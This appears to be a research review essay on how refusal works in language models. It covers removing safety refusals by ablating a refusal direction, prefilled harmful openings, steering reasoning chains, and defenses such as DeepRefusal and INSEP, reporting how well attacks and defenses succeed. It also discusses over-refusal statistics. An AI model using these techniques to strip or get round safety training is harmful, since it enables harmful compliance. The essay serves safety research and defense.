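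This is the most direct evidence that repeated wording makes refusal easier to ablate, but it comes from one small model that had already been safety-trained. Labunets removed only one direction at a time, so the experiment doesn't show how much refusal would remain if several were removed. Even with sixteen openings, one direction controlled a large share of the refusals.

Another experiment supports the explanation less than it seems to. Labunets took one small training step in the finished model towards a refusal's first token and found that the activations moved along the refusal direction. Steps towards a harmful answer or a random English word moved them the other way. But this model's layers already linked that direction to refusal words, so a training step towards refusal would probably move the activations along it regardless of how the direction had formed.

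### Explaining the topic before refusing

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) changed the whole reply instead of its first word. They fine-tuned three chat models on 4,289 harmful requests, each paired with an "extended refusal", and 5,711 ordinary instructions to keep the models useful. An extended refusal gives a neutral overview of the topic, then refuses, then explains the ethical reason. The table shows refusal rates on 550 harmful questions before and after ablation.

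| Model | Original model | Extended refusal | Coherent replies after ablation, extended refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% → 20.7% | 100.0% → 92.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100.0% → 90.9% | 98.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100.0% → 96.7% | 96.2% |

The original models remained fully coherent after ablation, while the extended-refusal models lost 1 to 11 points in coherence. Llama 2 and the smaller Qwen also lost about five points on MMLU. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal had become intertwined with the models' general abilities, so ablation could no longer remove refusal without harming those abilities.

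A simpler possibility is that refusal is as compact as before but occurs later than where they looked. They searched for the refusal direction in activations on the prompt, when a model trained on extended refusals is about to write a neutral overview. The model may settle on refusing only several sentences later, partly in response to what it has written.

The refusal score may also overstate how often these models refuse. The judge labeled replies as safe or unsafe, so a harmless overview with no refusal after it could count as a refusal. The main comparison doesn't include a model fine-tuned on the same requests with brief refusals, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the extra safety training.

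Abu Shairah and colleagues attribute the result to the distance between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, which ablation reduced less in the extended-refusal models. This explanation fits Llama 2 poorly. After ablation, the extended-refusal model refused far more often than the original (92.7% of the time versus 20.7%), even though its distance was smaller (61.0 versus 83.3).

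This training makes safety deeper in the sense that refusal becomes harder to separate from the rest of what the model does, at least with this method. Safety would be deeper in a stronger sense if refusal depended on the model's grasp of why a request is harmful, but nothing here shows that it does. Each reply gives the ethical reason after the refusal, so the stated reason can't be what leads the model to refuse in that reply. HARC aims to make refusal depend on recognizing harm by training the harm signal and the refusal signal to occur together.

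### Training models to refuse without the direction

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, make ablation part of the training. Their method, DeepRefusal, removes the refusal direction at random while the model learns to refuse anyway. The activation h at a given layer and token becomes

h' = h − QM r̂r̂ᵀh

During training, the method ablates the refusal direction at a given layer and token only if two random variables, Q for the layer and M for the token, both equal 1. Each equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so if p were 0.5, the method would ablate about a quarter of the activations. Some training examples also begin the reply with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful text, so that the model learns to refuse even after starting a harmful reply.

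Xie and colleagues report that DeepRefusal reduced harmful compliance by about 95% across six kinds of attack and four model families, with little loss of ability. They computed the refusal direction once, before training, because directions recomputed during training were unstable. The model therefore learns to refuse without that direction. It could do this by spreading refusal widely or by moving it to another direction, and the fact that it still refuses after the original direction is ablated doesn't show which.

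Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, make a similar objection, that robustness of this kind is tied to the estimate used in training. Their own method, also called INSEP, trains the model so that harmful and harmless requests look alike along the difference in means. It reduces

d = (m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁ + v₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the average components of harmful and harmless requests along that direction, and v₁ and v₂ are the variances. If the averages are 4 and −1 and both variances are 1, d is 25/2 = 12.5. If training moves the averages to 2 and 1, d falls to 0.5 and the two groups overlap heavily. Ablation then removes little that distinguishes them. Other parts of the training objective keep the model's original refusals and its answers to harmless requests.

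Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defenses under five attacks on eight models. ReFAT and ART resemble DeepRefusal, which they did not include. AMRA disguises the activations that mark refusal, and the other three are more general safety methods. The first three columns of figures are for Qwen 2.5 7B. Harm is a classifier's score from 0 to 1, and a direct reply is one that answers the question asked. The overall score is averaged over the models and combines low harm with reply quality, low over-refusal and retained MMLU accuracy.

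| Defense | Harm after ablation | Harm in the worst of five attacks | Direct replies | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 99% | 0.47 |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 100% | 0.80 |
| Representation Rerouting | 0.80 | 0.91 | 99% | 0.56 |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.60 | 97% | 0.56 |
| LAT | 0.61 | 0.86 | 83% | 0.52 |
| Booster | 0.43 | 0.77 | 98% | 0.47 |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.85 | 99% | 0.39 |
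| AMRA | 0.04 | 0.12 | 53% | 0.38 |

AMRA scored lowest for harm on this model, but only because it often failed to give a usable reply. Similarly, LAT scored 0.003 for harm on Llama 3.2 1B but refused 86% of harmless requests. Every defense except INSEP did worse overall than no defense on at least one model. ART held up fairly well against ablation but not against the strongest attack, which supports the objection to training against one estimate of the direction.

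INSEP had the highest overall score on all eight models, and on seven of them when only the worst attack counted. The comparison favors INSEP in some ways. Brugere and colleagues both designed it and ran the comparison, its training directly covered one of the five attacks, and the prompts used to estimate the attack directions largely overlapped with its training data. The other defenses used their published settings. Tuning those settings on Qwen 2.5 7B raised Representation Rerouting's score from 0.46 to 0.76, compared with 0.86 for INSEP. The researchers did not test an attacker who optimizes a new direction for the defended model or fine-tunes it.

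INSEP trains a model to repeat its own earlier refusals. This teaches the model no new reasons for refusing, but it makes the refusals much harder to ablate. Resistance to ablation can therefore increase without any improvement in the model's understanding of harm, so easy ablation in an ordinary model is weak evidence that the model lacks this understanding.

### Reasons in place of stock refusals

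OpenAI wrote in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) that it is exploring training methods meant to teach models why its principles matter. Kim and Kim (2026) tested a much simpler form of teaching with reasons in *Refuse without Refusal*. They split each reply in a safety dataset into a stock refusal and the reason for it, then fine-tuned base models on different combinations of these parts. Each version used the same 256 harmful requests, along with 1,024 ordinary instructions.

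The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B then answered harmless XSTest requests that sound dangerous, and harmful requests from two benchmarks.

| Reply to harmful requests in training | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests answered (AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 39% | 2%, 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 3%, 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% | 2%, 4% |
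| One of 15 varied refusals, then reason | 55% | 2%, 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2%, 6% |
| Reason only, in general terms | 66% | 3%, 2% |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 80% | 4%, 5% |

Adding a reason after a stock refusal did not reduce over-refusal. Removing the stock refusal did, but adding a polite opening that contained no refusal brought most of the over-refusal back. Much of it therefore seems to come from starting every reply the same way. Models also over-refused less when the reason named the requested act than when it referred only to "such a request".

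Kim and Kim argue that opening with a stock refusal leads the model to rely on alarming words instead of meaning. In one experiment, they used the stock refusal only for harmful requests containing a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless requests containing it, down from 88% when refusals gave only reasons. The effect sometimes extended beyond the chosen word. The share of harmless requests about money that the model answered fell from 60% to 42% even when the stock refusal was paired with a different word.

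Training on reasons alone slightly reduced safety on the direct harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct. On four benchmarks that include jailbreaks, however, Llama's average harmful compliance rate was 20% after training on reasons alone and 21% after training on both reasons and the stock refusal.

These experiments measure over-refusal, so they don't show whether training on reasons makes refusal harder to ablate. Labunets's explanation suggests that it might, because more varied openings should raise the stable rank, and Kim and Kim found that the first token of replies to harmful requests was less predictable in models trained on reasons alone. That benefit would come from the varied openings, not from the model understanding the reasons.

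*Beyond Shallow Alignment* compared ordinary supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization with training on longer reasoning, in which the model works through why a request is safe or harmful before deciding. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, the refusal directions from the two ordinary methods were more similar to each other than to the direction from training on reasoning. The direction therefore depends on the form of the training as well as on the model.

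In Llama and Qwen, the difference in means peaked towards the later middle layers after ordinary training but grew gradually across the network after training on reasoning. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* describes the gradual pattern as a more distributed kind of refusal. However, a signal spread over many layers could still lie along one direction, so ablating that direction at every layer might still remove it.

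The behavioral results don't show a unique benefit from reasoning either. In Llama, training on reasoning instead of standard supervised fine-tuning reduced harmful compliance on the StrongREJECT benchmark from 34.3% to 6.7% and over-refusal from 59.6% to 42.8%. Preference optimization did better on both measures, at 1.2% and 34.4%, without any written reasoning, but it used a smaller and differently balanced set of prompts, so the comparison isn't exact.

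## Refusal in models that reason before they answer

Training a model to reason in writing changes where its decision to refuse can be held, as well as the geometry of its refusals. In an ordinary chat model, the decision must be in the activations by the time the reply begins. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, often several paragraphs long, which becomes part of its input as it continues, so the decision can also be held in that text.

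A model's activations and its chain of thought carry the decision to refuse in different ways. When a model receives the same request twice, its activations at the end of the prompt are the same, but its chain of thought usually differs because the model picks each token partly at random and every later token can attend to that choice. One run can therefore end in a refusal and the other in an answer. Ablating the refusal direction also leaves existing text unchanged, so if the chain of thought already includes a statement that the request is forbidden, that statement remains in the edited model's context.

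### How much the text settles

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four open models. Three learned to reason by distillation, which means imitating a larger model's output. These were Qwen3 8B and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, one built on Llama 8B and one on Qwen 7B. The fourth, GPT-OSS 20B, learned through reinforcement learning. Its training included deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to recall safety policies and reason about them before answering.

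For each of 2,446 harmful or borderline requests, the model wrote five chains of thought and then five answers from each chain. A judge model scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If a chain's text determines the score, answers that share a chain should vary less than answers that share only the request. For example, if every answer from one chain scores 0 and every answer from another scores 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 across both chains but 0 within each.

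| Model | Average standard deviation, same request | Same request and same chain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Llama 8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek Qwen 7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of this drop comes from the smaller sample, because five scores tend to have a smaller standard deviation than 25 scores from the same source. When one outcome is rare, this effect alone can more than halve the average standard deviation. The figures for the three distilled models are therefore weaker evidence than they look, but GPT-OSS's fifteenfold drop is far too large to explain this way. Results for individual requests are also convincing. For one request about identity theft, the DeepSeek Llama model complied every time after two of its chains and refused every time after the other three.

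But a complete chain often ends with a verdict. In the published GPT-OSS examples, the model writes that it must refuse and then refuses. Holding such text constant fixes the outcome, whether the reasoning produced the verdict or only recorded it. To find where in the chain the outcome was determined, Yamaguchi and colleagues cut chains off after each sentence and had the model finish each shortened chain ten times. They did this for 32 requests per model, chosen because different chains for the same request led to opposite outcomes.

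Whether the DeepSeek Llama model refused or complied was usually settled early in its reasoning, often after the first sentence. Openings with nearly the same meaning had opposite effects. An opening that described another person asking for the information led to refusal in all 15 runs, while one that treated the question as the model's own puzzle led to an average compliance score of 0.98. The same openings had broadly similar effects in the DeepSeek Qwen model, perhaps because both models had learned from the same teacher model.

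GPT-OSS settled more gradually as it reasoned. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may teach a model to imitate the form of deliberation without its full function. They acknowledge that GPT-OSS is also larger, so training may not be the cause of the difference.

### Ablation in reasoning models

Yamaguchi and colleagues also looked for refusal directions by comparing requests a model consistently refused with ones it consistently answered. They took one direction from the template tokens at the end of the prompt and another from the average over the chain of thought. The two directions generally had low cosine similarity. The table shows average compliance scores after ablation on 24 requests that all four models normally refused.

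| Model | End-of-prompt direction ablated | Chain-of-thought direction ablated |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Llama 8B | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek Qwen 7B | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Ablation was less reliable than in ordinary chat models, but these were hard cases. On the full test set of 487 requests, ablating the chain-of-thought direction in GPT-OSS cut the share with an average score below 0.4 from 93.4% to 3.5%. At least by this measure, one direction still has a great deal of control over refusal in this model.

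Ablating the chain-of-thought direction typically cut scores on difficult math, science and reasoning tests by 5% to 30% in relative terms, whereas Arditi and colleagues saw almost no change on their general benchmarks. With the end-of-prompt direction ablated, GPT-OSS failed to finish its reasoning 39.9% of the time, sometimes because it got stuck in a loop.

Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that refusal is harder to separate from general ability in reasoning models. That may be true, but the tests also differ from those used on ordinary chat models. A small disturbance can build up over a long chain of thought, and a direction averaged over every reasoning token may reflect patterns of reasoning that have little to do with refusal. Ablating random directions on the same tests, and running those tests on ordinary chat models, would help distinguish these explanations.

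### Steering with the text fixed, removed or rewritten

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, varied the text and the activations separately in the DeepSeek Llama model. They used difference in means to find a refusal direction at the end of the prompt, then subtracted a multiple of it at one layer to steer the model away from refusal. They tested 100 harmful requests, all of which the model refused without steering.

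| Chain of thought | Steering during the answer | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
| Original | Yes | 39% |
| Removed | Yes | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering | No | 48% |

Keeping the original reasoning shows how much steering can do while the model still reads text that led to a refusal. A direction taken from the end of the reasoning did about as well (43%). When the reasoning is rewritten under steering, the intervention can affect both what the model writes and how it answers. In the last row, the unsteered model reads the rewritten text, so any change must come from the text. The abstract describes this as retaining 48% of the effect, but 48% is the compliance rate, about half of the 94% reached with steering.

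The four rows with reasoning form a two-by-two comparison of changes to the text and the activations. At least seven requests flipped only when both were changed, because 94 flipped with both changes and no more than 39 + 48 = 87 could have flipped with either change alone. Text and activations are not full backups for each other, because then changing only one would have left nearly all the refusals in place. They look more like two contributions to one total, as in the toy model where refusal depended on a sum.

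Yang and colleagues conclude that the original reasoning counteracts steering, since removing it raised compliance from 39% to 70%. The 70% figure is harder to interpret because they didn't test the model with no reasoning and no steering, and it might have answered some of these requests anyway.

Indirect evidence suggests that this missing baseline is low. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found that cutting the reasoning short made poorly aligned reasoning models refuse more often. This evidence is inconclusive because Yang and colleagues chose requests that the model refused with its reasoning in place, so removing the reasoning could only reduce refusals.

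Removing a chain of thought also changes the model's usual format. *Why2Speak* (2026) illustrates this problem in a different task, deciding whether to intervene. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Decisions made with the first half of the real reasoning were still closer to those made with the full text than decisions made with filler were, so the content had a modest effect of its own. A similar control would show how much of the 70% comes from losing the reasons for refusing.

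The original reasoning wasn't always an argument for refusal, either. In one published example where steering worked with the reasoning text held fixed, most of that text was about how to carry out the harmful task. Yang and colleagues used a safety classifier that agreed with human labels on 86% of 50 responses, so a difference of a few points, such as 39% versus 43%, means little.

### Considerations or a second store

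These results may mean that reasoning makes refusal depend on considerations such as who could be hurt or what a policy forbids, so different considerations would change the outcome. Or the reasoning text may only give the model a second place to store a decision it reached on other grounds.

Editing the reasoning could show whether a refusal depends on the reasons the model writes or only on the decision stored in the text. If it depends on the reasons, deleting them but keeping the verdict should weaken the refusal, and rewording them should make little difference. If the text only stores a decision, the verdict should be enough to sustain the refusal, and incidental wording could matter a great deal. Yang and colleagues noticed that the original chains in their examples stressed ethical reasons and the steered ones left them out, but they did not test whether removing those reasons would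 increase compliance.

The first-sentence result favors the storage reading for the DeepSeek Llama model, because openings with nearly the same content led to opposite outcomes. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) provides broader evidence from Qwen3 8B, Olmo 3 7B Think, Phi-4 Reasoning and GPT-OSS 20B. A linear probe on the activation at the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95, while the token itself predicted almost nothing.

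Being able to predict a decision doesn't mean that the model has already made it. Many requests are easy to classify, and a probe can do well by recognizing them even if the model later reasons its way to the same answer. Ri and colleagues therefore also cut the chains short and sampled eight answers from each partial chain. If q is the share that are refusals, they measure disagreement as

4q(1 − q)

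The measure is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0.19 when 95% of them agree. Its average was already below 0.2 after the first fifth of the reasoning. However, if the model had to answer right at the cut, as the description suggests, the low average shows only that answers from the same partial chain agree with one another. The rest of the reasoning could still have switched them all to the opposite answer.

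Their sentence-level test deals with this better. They looked for places where the reasoning swung from favoring refusal to favoring compliance or back, and sampled 100 answers from just before and just after each swing. Only 15% to 34% of chains had a swing, and 71% to 92% of the swings had no significant effect on the answer. About three quarters occurred when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. Of the swings that had a significant effect, 87% to 98% moved the answers in the direction the text implied, so the reasoning occasionally seems to work as deliberation.

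Ri and colleagues found no model in which reasoning reduced both harmful compliance and over-refusal, as it should if it helped models weigh considerations well. Turning reasoning on left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests. Where the outcome did change, three models complied more overall and GPT-OSS refused more. Inserting safety reminders into Olmo's reasoning also reduced one error but increased the other, with harmful compliance falling from 70.6% to between 31% and 38% and over-refusal rising from 21.2% to between 44% and 49%.

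These findings are compatible with the gradual decisions that Yamaguchi and colleagues saw in GPT-OSS. Yamaguchi's group had selected the few requests on which the model's chains of thought led to opposite outcomes, whereas Ri and colleagues tested a broad set. The reasoning seems to carry forward an already likely decision on most requests, but it can change the outcome for a minority near the boundary between refusing and answering. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports small tests in which inserting new analysis into GPT-OSS's reasoning turned some refusals into answers and some answers into refusals.

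A decision stored early can still be based on reasons. The model may weigh harm in its activations while it reads the request and write its reasons down afterwards. These experiments test whether the model weighs harm in its written reasoning, so a negative result doesn't show whether it did so earlier.

### Larger models

The general point applies to any model that writes a chain of thought and then reads it, including the strongest models of 2026, though the percentages probably don't. Yang and colleagues tested one distilled model with 8 billion parameters, and DeepSeek has documented no safety-specific training for it. Its habit of deciding whether to refuse in one sentence may well come from copying another model's style. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, found a related weakness in small models that had learned safety reasoning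 from larger ones. When these models gave unsafe replies, as they still sometimes did, their activations were closer to those of the original model, as if the new reasoning had only partly replaced the old behavior.

GPT-OSS 20B is a better guide because its training resembles that of OpenAI's own reasoning models, but it is still small. The evidence on larger models is mostly behavioral. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) instructed the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, to leave a concern about values out of its answer. The model raised the concern in its reasoning in 83 of 100 cases and dropped it every time. A consideration can therefore appear in the reasoning text without controlling the answer, although here the model was following an instruction to set it aside.

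*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) reports that in nearly every refusal the researchers examined, the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 ended its chain of thought without writing anything in it. But when they forced the chain to be empty, the model refused only 3 of 100 queries. The empty chain is therefore mostly a sign that the decision to refuse was made elsewhere, presumably in the activations.

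Whether reasoning models refuse also depends on how plainly a request states its purpose. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), they responded safely to essentially all harmful requests stated outright, but to only 52% to 60% of those whose purpose they had to piece together from fragments. The gap should be small if refusal depended on the purpose the model inferred. But in some of the failures the model may never have inferred the purpose, so a stricter test would count only failures in which the model identifies the harm in its reasoning.

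No published experiment has repeated the steering comparison on the strongest proprietary models. Outsiders can't edit these models' activations, and Yang and colleagues point out that developers don't release the reasoning in unaltered form. Reading the reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its extended thinking. Good reasons in such a model's chain of thought would be weak evidence that those reasons led to the refusal, unless someone with access to the model changed the reasons and saw the answer change.

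## What safety depth means and whether easy removal shows a lack of it

Researchers often call safety training shallow, but they mean different things by the word. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call it shallow because it mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* calls it shallow because editing one direction removes refusal. A model could be shallow by one of these standards and deep by the other. The table separates five senses of depth.

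| Sense | Safety is deeper when |
|---|---|
| Token depth | training affects the whole reply and not just its opening |
| Computational depth | the decision to refuse forms later, after more processing of the request |
| Redundancy | more independent routes lead to refusal, so blocking one leaves the others |
| Entanglement | removing refusal damages more of the model's other behavior |
| Responsiveness to reasons | behavior in new cases follows whatever makes a request harmful or harmless |

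Only responsiveness to reasons directly concerns principles. A filter that checks a reply after every token and stops it when a banned word appears has great token depth, because it works as well at the five-hundredth token as at the first. Running several copies would add redundancy. But the filter would still block a history of chemical warfare and let through dangerous instructions that avoided the banned words.

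Two real models show a similar mismatch between computational depth and responsiveness to reasons. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* used matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests and copied activations from one to the other at different layers. By layer 16, copying in the harmless request's activations no longer had a consistent effect on the refusal signal in Llama 3.1 8B, but it still lowered the signal in Olmo 3 7B. Llama therefore seems to settle on refusing at an earlier layer, yet its refusals respond to a wider range of moral content than Olmo's, which respond mostly to harm. The contrast is imperfect, because copying in the harmful request's activations still raised Llama's signal at layer 16.

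### Beyond the first few tokens

The standard account of token depth comes from Qi and colleagues. They tested the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 330 harmful requests and found that 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then made the base model, which has had no safety training, begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". Its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The same opening lowered the rate for the base version of Gemma 7B from 85.4% to 1.0%. Text that opens with a refusal rarely goes on to comply, and a base model has already learned this pattern from ordinary writing. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than the opening of its replies.

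To find out whether it does, Qi and colleagues compared the chat and base models' predictions at each token of a harmful reply. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

D = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

Here p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities that the chat model and the base model assign to w as the next token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. D is 0 when the two models make identical predictions. D was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful reply was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would.

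A simple calculation shows why this matters. The probability of a harmful reply is

P(harmful reply) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Suppose a base model begins a harmful reply with probability 0.8 and, once it has begun, continues it with probability 0.9, so it gives a harmful reply 72% of the time. If training lowers only the first probability, to 0.001, the total falls to 0.0009 and the model looks almost perfectly safe. But if someone else supplies the opening, the probability of a harmful reply rises to 0.9. The measured effect was smaller but still large. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first 5 tokens of a harmful reply, Llama 2 went on to give harmful content 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens it did so 57.0% of the time.

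*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers the explanation that a model tends to continue as its text began, so the first few tokens largely determine whether the rest of the reply refuses or complies. Training can then succeed by changing those tokens and leaving the rest to the model's existing tendencies.

Qi and colleagues also found a way to increase token depth. They fine-tuned Llama 2 to refuse 256 harmful requests, and about half the time they placed up to 100 tokens of a harmful reply before the refusal. Afterwards, the model completed harmful replies 2.8% of the time when they supplied the first 5 tokens, and 4.5% when they supplied 40. The improvement was smaller against adversarial suffixes, whose success rate on the same benchmark fell from 36.5% to 18.4%, and further fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the model's safety. In Princeton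 University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, Prateek Mittal, one of the researchers, called deep alignment necessary but not sufficient for more robust defenses.

The refusals in this training came from the original model, as with INSEP, so the model learned no new reasons for refusing. The same could be true of later methods that increase token depth. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed the text of unsafe replies at each token position. Between tokens 20 and 100, a staged form of preference optimization suppressed it 2.7 times as strongly as the standard form. This is a large gain in token depth, but it doesn't show what the model bases its refusals on.

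A model that lacks token depth can still represent harm internally. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the template tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply, then tested how well a linear probe on those tokens could separate harmful replies from harmless ones. The probe worked better the later in the reply the tokens were inserted. The last token of the reply itself gave a much weaker signal. The evidence of harm inside a model can therefore be clearer later in a reply, when the model is less likely to refuse.

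Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, instead made use of the opening's influence. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B begin every turn by assessing the user's intent and writing a decision, such as "comply" or "refuse", before replying. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on conversations in which an attacker spreads a harmful request over several messages. One version of the reward checked only that the decision was correct and that some reply followed it, while the other used a separate model to judge the reply.

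If this training had improved only the decision, overwriting the decision should have undone the improvement. Ma and colleagues tested this on 104 attacks by replacing the model's assessment and decision with their own and letting it write the reply. When they wrote "refuse", even the untrained models always replied safely, much as a base model does when its reply begins with an apology. When they wrote "comply", the untrained models became far less safe, but the trained models held up much better. The Llama model rewarded only for its decision was about as safe after "comply" as when it made the decision itself.

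Training had therefore hardened the reply as well as the opening commitment, probably because it adjusted the model by default on every token of a rewarded turn, including the reply. Hardening the reply also gave Llama some redundancy, since a safe reply no longer depended on the written decision.

The protection had limits. Ma and colleagues also wrote "refuse" and then supplied the first tokens of a harmful reply. The trained Llama stayed mostly safe after a few tokens and gradually became less safe as they supplied more. In Qwen3, training made only a marginal difference, and this disappeared as the harmful text grew longer. The same method can evidently produce quite different token depth in two models of the same size.

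They also report that training changed the models' predictions most around the decision and less afterwards. This result is hard to interpret because they measured the change along the original model's direct answer, which contains no assessment or decision. The overwriting experiment is better evidence about what the training changed.

### The argument from removal

None of this settles whether refusal rests on principles, but the refusal direction may seem to. The argument goes like this:

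1. Erasing one direction stops the model from refusing.
2. The erasure leaves the model's other abilities intact.
3. Nobody could remove a commitment rooted in principles so cheaply.
4. So the model's refusals are not rooted in principles.

Arditi and colleagues draw the weaker conclusion that such a simple and easily disabled mechanism raises concerns about the robustness of current training. The full argument also involves inferring what refusal is based on from how easily it disappears.

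Ablating one direction stops most refusals of harmful requests in ordinary chat models. It works less well on refusals of incomplete or impossible requests, on Llama 2 with its default system prompt, and on some reasoning models. The effect also depends on training. Labunets found that ablation removed fewer refusals when the training examples had more varied openings. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train models to keep refusing while refusal directions are ablated. Under ablation, these models complied with 2.5% of harmful requests on average, compared with 5.5% to 22.4% for other defenses. The argument from easy removal therefore applies at most to models trained in the usual way.

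### What survives when refusal is gone

The evidence that other abilities survive comes mainly from benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, which would miss most changes in what a model tends to do. A model could stop caring whether anyone gets hurt and still answer chemistry questions correctly. (In reasoning models even the ability scores fall, as Yamaguchi and colleagues found.)

A better test would look at choices that don't involve refusal. For example, an assistant that manages a client's accounts might report a loss or hide it, while carrying out the task either way. In preliminary experiments on behavior other than refusal, Arditi and colleagues saw no change in their modified models' personality, but they present this only as suggestive.

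Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for such changes more systematically. The study compared Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B with "abliterated" versions, which had the refusal direction deleted from their weights. Each model read the same analysts' reports on 60 companies listed in Warsaw and predicted every week, for 18 weeks, whether each share would rise or fall. No model refused the task in any of the 21,600 predictions, so the edit had no refusals to remove.

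The edited models were more optimistic, predicting a rise more often than the originals by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. Both also used fewer words expressing uncertainty when they had to criticize their own predictions. Stated confidence fell slightly in Gemma and rose in Qwen. Qwen followed the required format just as well after the edit, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain its shift.

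This is good evidence that removing refusal can change decisions unrelated to refusing, and that ordinary benchmarks can miss the change. It is not evidence of a loss of values, because optimism about share prices isn't a moral quality. Fafuła also didn't test a model edited along a random direction, so an equally large edit along a different direction might have had a similar effect.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* tested the models' accuracy on moral judgments, which is closer to testing their values. Ablating the refusal direction barely changed accuracy in Olmo 3 (from 0.75 to 0.73) but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.604 in Llama 3.1, where ablating random directions left it at about 0.747. Refusal and moral judgment are therefore entangled in Llama. The Olmo result is less informative because that model refused only a quarter of the test requests before ablation, which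 left little refusal to remove.

Neither result gives much support to the argument that easy removal shows a lack of safety depth. If ablation damages moral judgment, as in Llama, then refusal was connected to moral judgment, which counts against that conclusion. If ablation leaves moral judgment intact, as in Olmo, refusal may never have depended on moral judgment, or moral judgment may have fed into the refusal signal without depending on it. Erasing the signal would leave the judgment intact in both cases.

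### A long check with a one-word answer

That second possibility is the main problem for the claim that a commitment rooted in principles would be hard to remove. A program that decides whether a company may sign a contract might compare every clause with thousands of pages of law, look up earlier cases, weigh the exceptions and return "yes" or "no". Another part of the system then signs the contract if the answer is "yes".

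Now suppose someone deletes the line that passes on the answer, so the system signs every contract. The program still analyzes the clauses and produces the right answer, but the answer no longer affects anything. Deleting the same line would have had the same result if the program had only searched the contract for the word "illegal", so the deletion doesn't show that the check was simple.

The low cost of the deletion doesn't show a lack of depth either. Arditi and colleagues estimate that removing refusal from a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $5 in computing, and deleting a line from the legal program costs nothing. In both cases, the cost depends on how narrow the output is and how much access the person has.

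Language models resemble the program in at least one way, since their activations often still contain signs of harm after refusal has failed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, similarly accepts that localized refusal components support the idea that some refusal is modular, but not the idea that safety as a whole is just a filter added at the end.

Still, easy removal could be some evidence of a shallow trigger, even if it isn't proof. How much depends on how often ablation would work on a model that did weigh principles. In the odds form of Bayes' rule,

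new odds = old odds × P(removal works | trigger) / P(removal works | principles)

Suppose, for illustration, that ablation works on 95% of models with a shallow trigger. If it also works on 90% of models that weigh principles, because nearly all of them pass the result through one signal, a successful ablation multiplies the odds that a model has a shallow trigger by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which is almost no evidence. If it works on only 30% of them, because the rest spread their principles over many separate controls, the factor is 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. The disagreement is therefore partly about how a network that weighs principles would be organized, and studying refusal alone can't settle that.

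A defender of the argument can reply that the legal program has a serious weakness. Its careful reasoning affects the company's conduct only through one line of code. If that line fails, nobody gets a warning, and no later step stops the signing. People who hold a principle usually act on it in more than one way. They may object, hesitate halfway through, warn someone, or do the task badly. A commitment that can affect behavior in only one way is shallow in the causal sense, however much thought goes into it.

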